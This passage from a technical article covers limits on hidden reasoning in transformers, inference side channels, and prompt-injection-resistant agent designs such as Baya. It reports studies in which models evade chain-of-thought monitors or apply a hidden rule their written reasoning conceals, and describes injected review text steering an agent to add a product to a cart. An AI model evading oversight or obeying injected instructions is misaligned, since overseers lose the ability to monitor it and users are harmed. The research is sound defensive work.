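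Software testers often measure how many of a program's branches their tests have exercised. This measure is useless for a dense transformer, because a single prompt exercises all the code. To find out how a model reached a decision, researchers have to study its activations, for instance by training classifiers on them, as a later section describes.

### A limit on hidden reasoning

The fixed structure does give an auditor a limit on how many operations can run in sequence before the model produces a token. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. When a 60-layer model processes token 100 at layer 5, it can use what layer 4 computed for the 99 earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed for any of them. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a generated token, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows must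 go through text. Developers monitor the intermediate text a model writes before answering, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. They treat the model as a circuit whose gates take at most two numbers each. The depth of the function f that a network computes is:

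Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of the model's weights, because otherwise a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for any function. Opaque serial depth applies the same measure to the computation between points that a person can interpret, such as generated tokens.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs one multiplication and one `relu`, for a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2, because two pairs can be added at the same time, followed by their sums) and applies `relu` (1), for a depth of 4. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

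For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives a circuit depth of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Depth grows much more slowly than size because most of the extra weights are used in parallel. The method gives only upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of context:

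depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds 240 and doubling the context adds 60, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. An auditor can calculate a model's depth from its design and planned training method before training begins.

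### The circuit-complexity result

Theorists have a related result about which problems a transformer can solve in one pass, based on the class TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines this class using circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, which may have any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

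TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers in O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves this by building a constant-depth circuit for each component and connecting the circuits. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of components in sequence is fixed.

Suppose a prompt lists direct flights between cities and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. Most theorists believe this problem, graph connectivity, lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length. A model that writes a chain of thought can build up a list of reachable cities token by token. More generally, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024)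 shows how a transformer can evaluate a circuit gate by gate, writing down each result.

The strength of the limit depends on the assumed precision. With a constant number of bits, the same 2024 work shows that transformers fall into AC⁰, a weaker class without MAJORITY gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a constant-depth transformer stays within these classes even if the model is wider or the prompt contains blank padding tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

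An auditor should be careful about applying the theorem to a product, because it depends on an unproved assumption about TC⁰ and describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It doesn't give the number of cities a particular 60-layer model can handle. Opaque serial depth gives a figure for that model, but no theorem establishes which tasks need a depth of more than 4,920.

Experiments give some idea of how much computation fits into a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that current models struggle to discover multi-step plans without writing anything down, and that this limit holds across its tests. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), however, finds that models can complete many more hidden steps than researchers had thought, though the number of layers still limits them. In one experiment, a model judged every applicant in the test set by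 a hidden rule, while its written reasoning showed no trace of the rule and appeared to address only the stated task. A model can therefore follow a simple hidden policy despite the limit on depth.

The limit also doesn't force a model to reason in honest or even readable text. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human-made material, such as text or code, so the depth figure doesn't change if later training garbles the chain of thought. They chose this rule so that auditors could apply it before training, and they recommend measuring separately how much a monitor can learn from the text.

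### Designs that reason in hidden states

Some newer designs let a model do more computation between tokens. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Meta's COCONUT skips tokens during reasoning and feeds the last layer's output back in as the next input. The table applies the rules in Sheffield and colleagues' paper to the 60-layer model above, for 1,000 steps of reasoning.

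| Design | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, reasoning in text | 4,920 |
| The same layers run four times per token, reasoning in text | 19,680 |
| 60 layers, reasoning in hidden states | 4,920,000 |

A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops performs the same steps for every input of a given length, whether it loops four times or 4,000. Its control flow is fixed, but with many loops the limit on hidden reasoning is too high to be useful. The auditor's assurance came from the small number of steps, just as it came from the 50-payment cap in the invoice program. Some looped designs also vary the number of loops from one token to the next, so their trace is not fixed either.

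Other changes have similar effects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the longest path grows in proportion to the length of the text in a model with recurrent blocks, which carry a hidden state from each token to the next. In an ordinary transformer, it grows only with the logarithm of that length. If a model can store hidden states in a permanent memory and read them back later, the length of the longest path has no limit.

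There is some evidence that models use the extra depth. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested latent-reasoning models on problems that involve following a chain of links through a graph. The experimenters swapped the destinations of two links at a chosen distance from the start, one on the correct route and one on a false trail. They then looked for the step at which the swap began to affect the hidden state. In one of the variants tested, the results suggest that the model searched outward through the graph step by step.

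Sometimes the depth depends almost entirely on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, generates text by repeatedly revising a whole draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

The subject drew wider attention in September 2026, when Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, described OpenAI's Astra model as using a looped design. Safety researchers worried that this would make its reasoning harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model in 2023 (statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*).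 Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, but so does making the model larger. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI found that the model could evade monitors of its chain of thought, mostly in tests that instructed it to, but found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this is due to the architecture. Pachocki considers chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and expects it to get worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

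### Where a deployed model departs from fixed computation

Programmers make a program oblivious by adding work whose results they throw away. Engineers who run a language model for thousands of customers instead skip any work that a particular input doesn't need. Each shortcut makes the amount or location of the work depend on the text again.

The most basic variation is the length of the answer. A model generates tokens until it produces a special end token, so the text determines how many passes it makes. Anyone who can time the encrypted reply can estimate its length, which hints at the kind of question asked. Many services also send each token as soon as it is ready, and researchers showed in 2024 that the sizes of the encrypted packets can reveal a good deal about the wording. To hide the length completely, a provider would have to pad every answer to the maximum. With a limit of 4,000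 tokens, a 200-token answer would take 20 times as many passes.

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few of them for each token. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, so the amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but the choice of weights depends on the text. Someone who can see which weights are read from memory could therefore learn something about the tokens. Timing can also vary, which is why Sun and Xiao exclude these models from their theorems. In some routing schemes, tokens from different users compete for places in an expert, so one user's text can affect how the model processes another's. Routing does not weaken the limit on hidden reasoning, because the experts run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones.

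Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a smaller model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass, keeping those it accepts. One pass may produce five tokens of a stock phrase, while an unusual name may need one pass per token. Researchers had shown by 2024 that an observer who sees the timing of the reply can tell which parts were predictable, which can be enough to distinguish between likely topics.

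When `relu` sets a neuron's output to zero, software can skip the weights that would have multiplied it, a technique called activation sparsity. In the models that Jo and colleagues profiled, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens. Skipping weights saved 32% of the computation in one model that they cite, but the weights that the software reads then depend on the tokens. Jo and colleagues ran such a system inside a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to keep data secret even from the hardware's owner. From memory accesses alone, they reconstructed both prompts and answers, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of textual overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Reading all the weights every time would prevent this leak but give up the saved computation.

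### The shared prompt cache

Prompt caching saves more work than most of these shortcuts, and it has led to the most research on defences. Before a model can answer, it has to compute keys and values (k and v in the listing) for every token in the prompt. If two prompts begin with the same text, the keys and values for that part are identical, because they depend only on each token and those before it. A server can therefore store and reuse them for the next prompt that starts the same way.

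This reuse, called a cache hit, makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, one can tell from the delay whether another recently sent a particular text. Someone who knows most of a prompt can also test guesses about the rest, such as a patient's name in a standard form.

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, according to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026). vLLM, a widely used open-source server, offers separation as an option. How much separation slows responses depends on the model and on how often customers send the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time to the first token rose by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and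 by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

Chu and colleagues try to avoid most of that slowdown by keeping only sensitive text private. Their system, SafeKV, treats each new block of cached text as private, checks it in the background using pattern rules and, if necessary, language models, and then shares it if it passes. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the extra delay by up to 40.58% and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests. However, it can share sensitive text that its checks miss. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV and found that it failed to protect about 3% of prompts, including ones that identify a person indirectly, such as "I work in the only bakery in the city".

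The CacheSolidarity system restricts sharing based on who reuses cached text, not on what the text means. It records the owner of each cached block and flags the block when a second customer reuses it. From then on, customers can continue past that block only into blocks of their own. Many people can thus share the opening of a standard form, but someone guessing names can't keep testing them against another customer's entry.

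Pennas and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for constant-time code. If two caches differ only in other customers' data, an attacker's request produces the same hits and misses in both. The theorem has two exceptions: a request that matches the first block of someone else's prompt, and a correct guess at a block the system has not yet flagged. In tests on real prompts, about 4% fell under these exceptions. The checks took 0.007 milliseconds per request, and performance stayed within 5–10% of full sharing.

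*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) lets customers share the whole cache but disguises response times when someone appears to be guessing its contents. It counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive opening. Once an account exceeds the limit, which is one by default, Mirage delays every response for that opening so that a cache hit takes as long as a miss. The processor does other work during the delay.

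The guarantee is that no test on a single response can beat guessing by more than some small δ, provided that all the guesses count against the same opening, the delayed hits match genuine misses to within δ, and the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more. Yan and Zhang estimated δ at about 0.06 by training a classifier to tell hits from misses, and a better classifier could find a larger value. Of the known attacks they tried, the most successful had its success rate fall from 92.4% to at most 0.2% on a model with 14 billion weights.

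With Mirage, the median time to the first token for ordinary traffic was within 1.5% of an undefended server's. Separate caches added 44–46% to that time on the largest model tested. When Mirage imposed its delay, the first token took 418 milliseconds instead of about 150.

### How much of the saving survives

Sun and Xiao studied how the time saved by a cache hit affects other requests in the queue. Servers process requests in a queue and don't pause while work is waiting, so if a hit lets the server skip 68 milliseconds of work, every request behind it starts 68 milliseconds sooner. In one test with 16 requests waiting, all 16 finished 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier.

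A provider can delay the response to the request that hit the cache, but responses to the requests behind it still come back early, and an attacker can arrange for some of those requests to be her own. Sun and Xiao measure the leak as an "advantage", which is the probability that an observer answers "cached" when the text was cached, minus the probability that she answers "cached" when it was not. An observer who is always right has an advantage of 1, and one who guesses has an advantage of 0. A single test achieved an advantage between 0.96 and 0.99 against defences that disguise only the hit itself.

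Random delays help only if they are very long. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 required an average delay of 9 to 16 times the time saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. CacheSolidarity also failed this test. Its first hit between customers was readable with an advantage of about 0.98, which is consistent with the second exception in its theorem. Its flags were also readable, because a flag left by one customer's request changes how much of another customer's request the server can reuse.

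Sun and Xiao do not list Mirage among the defences they examined, but their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage delays responses only for the opening it is protecting, and Yan and Zhang consider it a strength that the processor keeps serving everyone else at full speed. However, Mirage is mainly designed to stop an attacker from reconstructing an unknown text over many guesses, whereas Sun and Xiao's test checks whether one known text is in the cache. They ran the test on their own servers rather than on a commercial service, and it worked less well under heavy load, when the server often discards cached text before anyone can test for it.

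They also prove that no better disguise can fully solve the problem. A customer can observe things such as response times and bills, so if text written by other people makes her responses noticeably faster, she can infer that they wrote it. Suppose a provider allows her an advantage of at most ε in detecting this for any one text, k other accounts have sent the text, and response times range over at most R seconds. Her average gain from their text is then at most R × k × ε. With R = 1 second, k = 1 and ε = 0.01, she gains at most 10 milliseconds on average, although a hit on 1,024 tokens saves the server 68 milliseconds. At ε = 0 she gains nothing, and the provider keeps the whole saving as idle processor time.

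Even a provider that wants only this idle time has to add pauses to get it. Sun and Xiao describe a server that shares cached text internally but releases each response according to a simulated schedule with no sharing between customers. In principle it leaks nothing, provided that it runs on a single machine with exact timers and that a request's output never depends on what else is in the batch. But the provider can't know precisely how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to lengthen every step that might contain a cache hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server these pauses, which continue whether or not more hits occur, use up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict step times.

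Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust one another, even though this gives up reuse between them. The provider often can't separate these groups alone, because it sees only accounts. If a reseller serves 500 firms through one account, they all share one cache unless the reseller sends a separate key with each firm's requests.

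## Agents that commit to a program before reading outside data

The arithmetic inside a language model follows nearly fixed steps, but an auditor can learn little about what the model will do by reading them. A scaffold's steps are easier to interpret because they are tool calls, such as searching a catalogue or sending an email. If a developer can fix those calls before the agent reads anything a stranger has written, an auditor can see in advance what the agent might do, but this is difficult because agents usually choose their calls based on what they read.

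### Why a reactive loop is open to what it reads

A reactive agent's model reads the whole history before each action, so a stranger who gets text into one tool result can influence every later action. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise product reviews. The agent fetches them with `get_reviews`. One review contains an instruction to buy the product, and the agent's next call is `add_to_cart`. Both calls are valid and the website carries them out correctly. The agent goes wrong because it chooses the second call after reading the reviews.

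Web agents are especially exposed because one page can mix a seller's listing with reviews, advertisements and comments, and the agent usually acts from the user's own logged-in account.

Planning ahead doesn't help if the plan is too vague. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a hybrid in which one model writes an overall plan and a reactive agent carries out each step. If a step is "find a well-reviewed kettle", the plan fixes the agent's goal but not its actions, because the agent still reads the reviews before it decides what to click.

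The same openness makes reactive agents good at recovering from unexpected results. In another of Piet and colleagues' examples, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description omits the word "tracker". A reactive agent responds to the empty result by searching for "COVID location". A program written in advance does this only if its author included that fallback.

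### Six patterns for restricting an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. Five are ordered roughly by how much freedom the agent has to combine steps, from least to most, and the sixth, context minimisation, can be added to any of them. Their case study of a file assistant illustrates most of the differences between the patterns. The user asks the assistant to find all the tax-related PDFs on his computer and move them to a folder called Taxes, and an attacker has planted instructions in one of the files.

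An action selector gives the assistant a list of commands that a developer wrote in advance, perhaps with blanks to fill in. The model translates the user's request into one or more of these commands and never sees the results, so planted text cannot affect which commands run. But the assistant can't judge whether a PDF is about tax. At best it can move every file with "tax" in its name, if the developer wrote that command, and a stranger could get a file moved by putting "tax" in its name. The pattern suits assistants that handle a short list of foreseeable requests, such as a shop's chatbot that looks up orders and directs customers to the password settings.

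With plan-then-execute, the file assistant might commit to one search command and one move command, but it still reads results as it fills in the details. The planted text cannot add a third command, but it could cause the model to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tool that its current step needs, so that text it reads during a calculation can't trigger an email. That would not stop this theft, which uses the planned tools in the planned order. The pattern also rules out tasks in which one result determines which tool to use next. A database assistant, for instance, cannot rewrite a query after seeing that the result doesn't answer the question.

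Map-reduce limits the influence of outside data more tightly. The scaffold sends each file to a separate model that has no tools, asks whether the file concerns tax, and accepts only a yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only these checked answers, then handles the files marked yes. Text planted in a file can get that file into the Taxes folder but cannot affect any other file.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same method to product reviews, having a model assess each review against set categories such as "good price". Someone has to choose the categories beforehand, so a common but unexpected complaint could go unreported. Some tasks, such as finding two contracts that contradict each other, can't be done by processing each document separately.

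The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. When a step requires information from such text, the privileged model sends a query to a quarantined model, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR$`. The privileged model can pass `$VAR$` to a tool without seeing its contents. It may still choose its steps one at a time, because the untrusted text can't influence the choice. If the file assistant sorted documents by tax year this way, the planted text could supply a folder name. That would be harmless only if the software checked that the name was a year.

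Dongol's analysis of this pattern assumes that the attacker can decide how the quarantined model computes its answer from everything in its prompt, including any secrets. An email assistant that gives the quarantined model both a stranger's message and the user's private correspondence could therefore send a reply with some of that correspondence hidden in it. Agents that follow this pattern also cannot do tasks in which the planner has to understand what it has found. For example, a coding assistant built this way might see the names and inputs of a library's functions but not the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

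Code-then-execute replaces the fixed list of calls with a program, which may also call quarantined models. Suppose a user asks his assistant to tell his regular collaborators that he will be away next week. A fixed list can't express this task because the number of emails isn't known in advance, but a program can loop over the people he writes to most often. A stranger who had sent the user enough messages might receive the announcement, but could not make the program delete anything. This pattern still excludes tasks whose instructions are in the data, such as carrying out every request in the user's email.

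Context minimisation limits the influence of the user's own text, which may be hostile or include text copied from a malicious website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the scaffold deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the results. The message can influence which cars the chatbot looks up but not how it describes the price. The answer also can't address anything in the message that isn't in the query.

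### Baya's named operations

Researchers first tried code-then-execute on agents with a small set of documented tools. Websites are harder, because the effect of a click depends on the page. A click at the same point on the screen might open a product, buy it or delete it, and many buttons appear only after an earlier click. Nobody can write a program of clicks in advance and be sure what it will do.

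Baya, the web agent that Chow and colleagues built, uses named operations instead of clicks. Each operation has a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs, what must be true before a program calls it, what it changes on the site, and how it can fail. The contract for a product search looks roughly like this:

```
search_products(query) -> list of products
each product    item code, name, price, in stock, rating, page address
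preconditions   query is not empty; valid login if the catalogue needs one
side effects    none (reads only)
errors          AuthenticationError if the site refuses access
                (no matches is not an error: returns an empty list)
```

The operation may fulfil its contract by calling the site's API or by using a hidden browser to open the search page and read the results. The program that uses the operation is the same in both cases.

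Chow and colleagues wrote these interfaces by hand for four test websites because the sites' existing interfaces were incomplete and badly documented. The forum's existing interface had only 16 operations, enough for a third of the tasks, and none let a user vote. The shop's documentation described a product's options as optional, but adding clothes to the basket failed unless the program specified a size and colour.

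A model could build such an interface by exploring the live site, but it would be reading strangers' text while doing so. Piet and colleagues describe how a planted comment could lead the model to write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to an attacker. Every later program that used the function would be compromised, even if the model that wrote the program had never seen the site. Chow and colleagues leave automating this step safely to future work.

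### Compiling, testing and running

A coding agent compiles each user request into a Python program. The agent works in a sandbox without network access or passwords, and it can read little beyond the request and the documentation for the operations the program can call. The catalogue for GitLab, a code-hosting site, has 1,028 operations from the site's own interface, so the agent searches short entries first and opens full contracts only for the operations it needs.

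It also writes tests that use mocks, which stand in for the website and return invented responses. If the request is to change a user's biography on the forum, the program sends one update and reports whether it worked. The tests simulate cases such as a success, a server error and an unreadable reply, and check that the program stops and reports each failure.

A separate process then runs the finished program with the login details and access to the live site. If a task involves judging free text, the program can call a quarantined model. Of the 627 programs that Chow and colleagues examined, only 13 contained such a call, and 11 of those made it when run. In the other 616 runs, no language model read anything from the website, so none could follow an instruction injected there.

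### Replanning from error messages

Mocks can reproduce only what the documentation covers. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, the documentation lists a quantity as optional when adding an item to a wishlist, but the live site returns an error without it. Baya can respond to such failures by rewriting the program, up to three times:

```
first program     add_to_wishlist(product)
error             HTTP 500: quantity is required
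second program    add_to_wishlist(product, quantity = 1)
```

This feedback is the only route from the live site back to the model that writes the programs. An attacker who could put words into an error message would regain the influence that the rest of the design removes. Ordinary software makes that easy. For instance, when Python fails to convert text into a number, its error message quotes the text. If a seller had typed an instruction into the price field, the message would pass it to the model just as it was deciding what to write next.

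Baya returns only diagnostics that the trusted interface deliberately generates, and withholds the values the program was handling. For example, it may report how many results a search found, but not the results themselves.

For this to work, the website's error messages must never repeat text that users wrote or values from earlier responses. Chow and colleagues treat any operation that repeats them as breaking its contract, and they exclude this from the attacks Baya is meant to withstand. Yet one of their sample errors includes the server's own reply, "Invalid filter field: category". Repeating "category" is harmless because the word came from the program. But a server that repeats an invalid field name might also repeat an invalid value, which could have come from a stranger's product page. An auditor would need to check every operation's error messages, and recheck them whenever the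 site's software changed.

Even if the assumption holds, outside data has some influence on the second program. Someone who can make an operation fail can trigger a rewrite and may be able to affect which diagnostic comes back. But they can't write the diagnostic, so they have far less influence than they would over a reactive agent.

Other designs are stricter or looser about feedback. *SPA* describes an agent that calls its planner once per request and gives up if anything fails, partly so that the planner cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until a checker accepts it. In tests with a small model, about a fifth of the runs ended before execution even with the information-flow checks switched off. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a web agent that also writes a program first but, if the program fails, switches to a reactive loop in which it can edit the code or change the plan. This lets it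 recover from more kinds of failure, but an attacker may then need only to cause an error to have a reactive agent to manipulate. Piet and colleagues suggest entering such a loop only after the user confirms, and with reduced permissions, such as read-only access.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents need to replan even when nobody is attacking them. A missing software package can break a fixed plan, and a programmer tracking down a bug can't know in advance which files she will need to read. They would let results influence the plan, with a model judging proposed changes from only narrow, structured information instead of raw text. They also note that only six of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo test set require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions. Good scores there are therefore little evidence of how well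 a fixed plan copes with surprises.

Baya replans only after a visible failure, so it doesn't handle every surprise. If the user types "furnture" for "furniture", the search may return an empty list. That is a legitimate result, so it doesn't trigger replanning, and the program can report that the shop has no furniture. The compiler could guard against this by asking the user about the odd spelling before it starts, or by writing a second, broader search into the program. Chow et al. and Piet et al. still prefer reactive agents for websites that change often, open-ended exploration, and jobs that span many sites.

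### Baya's results

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs working copies of a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum. They left out 42 tasks they judged ambiguous or impossible, and all 31 tasks that involved more than one site. They compared Baya with two reactive agents. One had only a browser, and the other also had the same interface documentation and site-specific advice as Baya. To measure security, they used 84 attacks from another benchmark, WASP, on the code-hosting site and the forum. The success and attack rates are each averages over three models, two of which are the same in both tests.

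| | Baya | Reactive, browser and interfaces | Reactive, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

Baya completed more tasks even though it was more restricted. Chow and colleagues suggest that named operations made the tasks easier than general-purpose browser actions would, and that Baya made good use of models' skill at writing code. The reactive agent with the interfaces had more decisions to get wrong, because at each step it also had to choose between the interfaces and the browser. They also think it helps to write out a task's conditions and test them before the program runs. In one task, a user asked for a customer's completed orders and total spending over the previous four months. The reactive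 agent filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer, so it reported someone else's figures. Baya's program filtered by all three.

However, much of Baya's lead comes from the forum, where it beat both reactive agents by at least 39.6 percentage points with every model. On the other three sites, the comparison with the reactive agent that had the interfaces depends on the model:

| Tasks completed outside the forum, of 475 | Baya | Reactive, browser and interfaces |
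|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 387 | 302 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 364 | 366 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 335 | 363 |

Baya trailed the reactive agent most on the shop's administration pages with Gemini, where it completed 70.7% of tasks and the reactive agent completed 86.0%. Some tasks take fewer steps in a browser. A customer can repeat an old order by clicking "Reorder", whereas Baya's program has to find the order, create a basket, add the item, supply the shipping and billing details, and submit the new order.

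Chow and colleagues conclude that the interfaces alone can't explain Baya's overall advantage, since the reactive agent had them too, and they attribute part of it to compiling. But Baya also ran inside commercial coding tools, had up to 15 minutes to compile each attempt, and used about twice as many tokens, while the reactive agent called the models directly and had to stop after 30 steps. Some of Baya's advantage may therefore come from better tools and more computation.

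### How much security the tests show

The attack figures in the first table count any run in which the agent took a step toward the attacker's goal. Attacks fully succeeded with only one combination of agent, model and site, in two of 36 attempts (5.6%). Baya's 0% is expected, because injected text can't add an operation to a finished program. But the attacks came from fixed templates, so they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with Baya's error messages.

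In some cases Baya completed fewer legitimate tasks with no measurable gain in security. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, Baya and the reactive agent with the interfaces both resisted every attack, but Baya completed only 61.1% of the legitimate tasks in the security test, while the reactive agent completed 91.7%. On GitLab with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Baya completed 50.0% and that reactive agent 77.7%, and attacks diverted the reactive agent only 2.1% of the time. But with Gemini on the forum, Baya completed 77.8% and the same reactive agent only 27.8%, and attacks diverted the reactive agent in 52.8% of runs. These percentages are rough guides at best, because the test paired each attack template with only two user requests.

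A reactive agent can also achieve a 0% attack success rate if it never sees the dangerous text. Untrusted Content Masking, a system by another group, hides the parts of a page that strangers may have written and has a quarantined model read them when necessary. It needs masking rules for each website, so Chow and colleagues could compare it with Baya only on GitLab. Both systems resisted all 48 attacks there and completed all the legitimate tasks in the security test. On the ordinary GitLab tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, masking completed 75.3% and Baya completed 92.9%. Masking cost $4.01 and took 469 seconds per task.

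Baya spends most of its extra time writing and testing a program for each new request. A firm that made the same request every day could reuse the program, which would reduce the average time per request, but the tests did not measure this. The figures also leave out the work of building the interfaces by hand and keeping them up to date.

### The price of a simpler plan language

An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in JSON, a plain format for structured data, instead of Python. Each plan listed the operations to call, their inputs and their order, and a fixed engine carried it out. The engine could filter results, repeat steps and follow conditions, but it could not run arbitrary code. Chow and colleagues tested both versions on the same tasks, with these results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

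| Site | JSON plans | Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Shop | 49.1% | 71.3% |
| Shop administration | 53.3% | 81.3% |
| Forum | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Average | 66.9% | 82.4% |

Python also did better on every site with the other two models. For Claude, the gap was widest on the two shop sites, where programs often have to build complicated requests, work through many pages of results, and rank what they find. The JSON version was much faster, at 82 seconds per task, but cost slightly more, at $0.73. It was an earlier design that used only about a seventh as many tokens, so the plan language may not fully explain Python's better results.

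A restricted language makes plans easier to check. The language in *SPA* has six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, calling a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. It does not allow arithmetic or text templates, so a checker can trace everything that each value depends on before the plan runs. Tracing values through a Python program that does its own calculations is harder. But a plan in *SPA* can't add two numbers, so a tool or a quarantined model would have to total a customer's orders.

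## What outside data can still do inside a fixed program

Once an agent has committed to a program, outside data can't add steps to it. But the program still reads that data, which affects what its steps do. Baya's guarantee does not cover this outcome manipulation.

### Values, judgments and branches

Outside data can change a value that a planned call uses. If an approved supplier raises a bill from $430 to $490, the invoice program pays $490.

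Outside data can also change a model's judgment inside a step. Suppose the firm has the quarantined model decide whether each invoice matches an order. Even if it contains no instructions, a confidently worded page might get a yes where a plainer one would get a no.

Finally, outside data can determine which prepared branch runs. Suppose the program sends bills of $500 or more to a manager and pays smaller ones automatically. A supplier who splits a $900 bill into two $450 bills gets both paid without the manager seeing either.

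Designers can limit the first kind of influence by specifying what may set each field of a tool call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads an error log that strangers can write to. The log may supply the path of the file that failed, but it cannot determine the tool or mark a change as approved. Trusted code checks that the path is valid and releases it into the file-path field only. The call itself also needs permission, because otherwise the log could trigger a second write whose fields are all acceptable. In 400 test episodes, the agents completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The checks do not cover whether the agent's patch fixes the bug.

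Judgments are harder to protect. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define what protection would mean. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that doesn't change the correct answer. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means inserting the text into the data. For example, a model that reviews scientific papers should give a paper the same score if its author adds a line about how highly experts regard it. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but with none for judgment. Their condition is also hard to test, because somebody has to know the correct answer to decide which additions are irrelevant. And it does not cover a forged total, which changes the answer that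 a careful reader would give.

### What a branch reveals

If a branch depends on private data, it leaks information about that data. Suppose the invoice program pays suppliers early when the firm's bank balance is above $100,000 and otherwise waits until the due date. A supplier who gets paid early can infer that the balance is high, even though no message mentioned it. So can anyone who sees when the program calls the payment tool. Dummy messages could hide the choice from someone watching the network, but not from the supplier, who sees when the money arrives.

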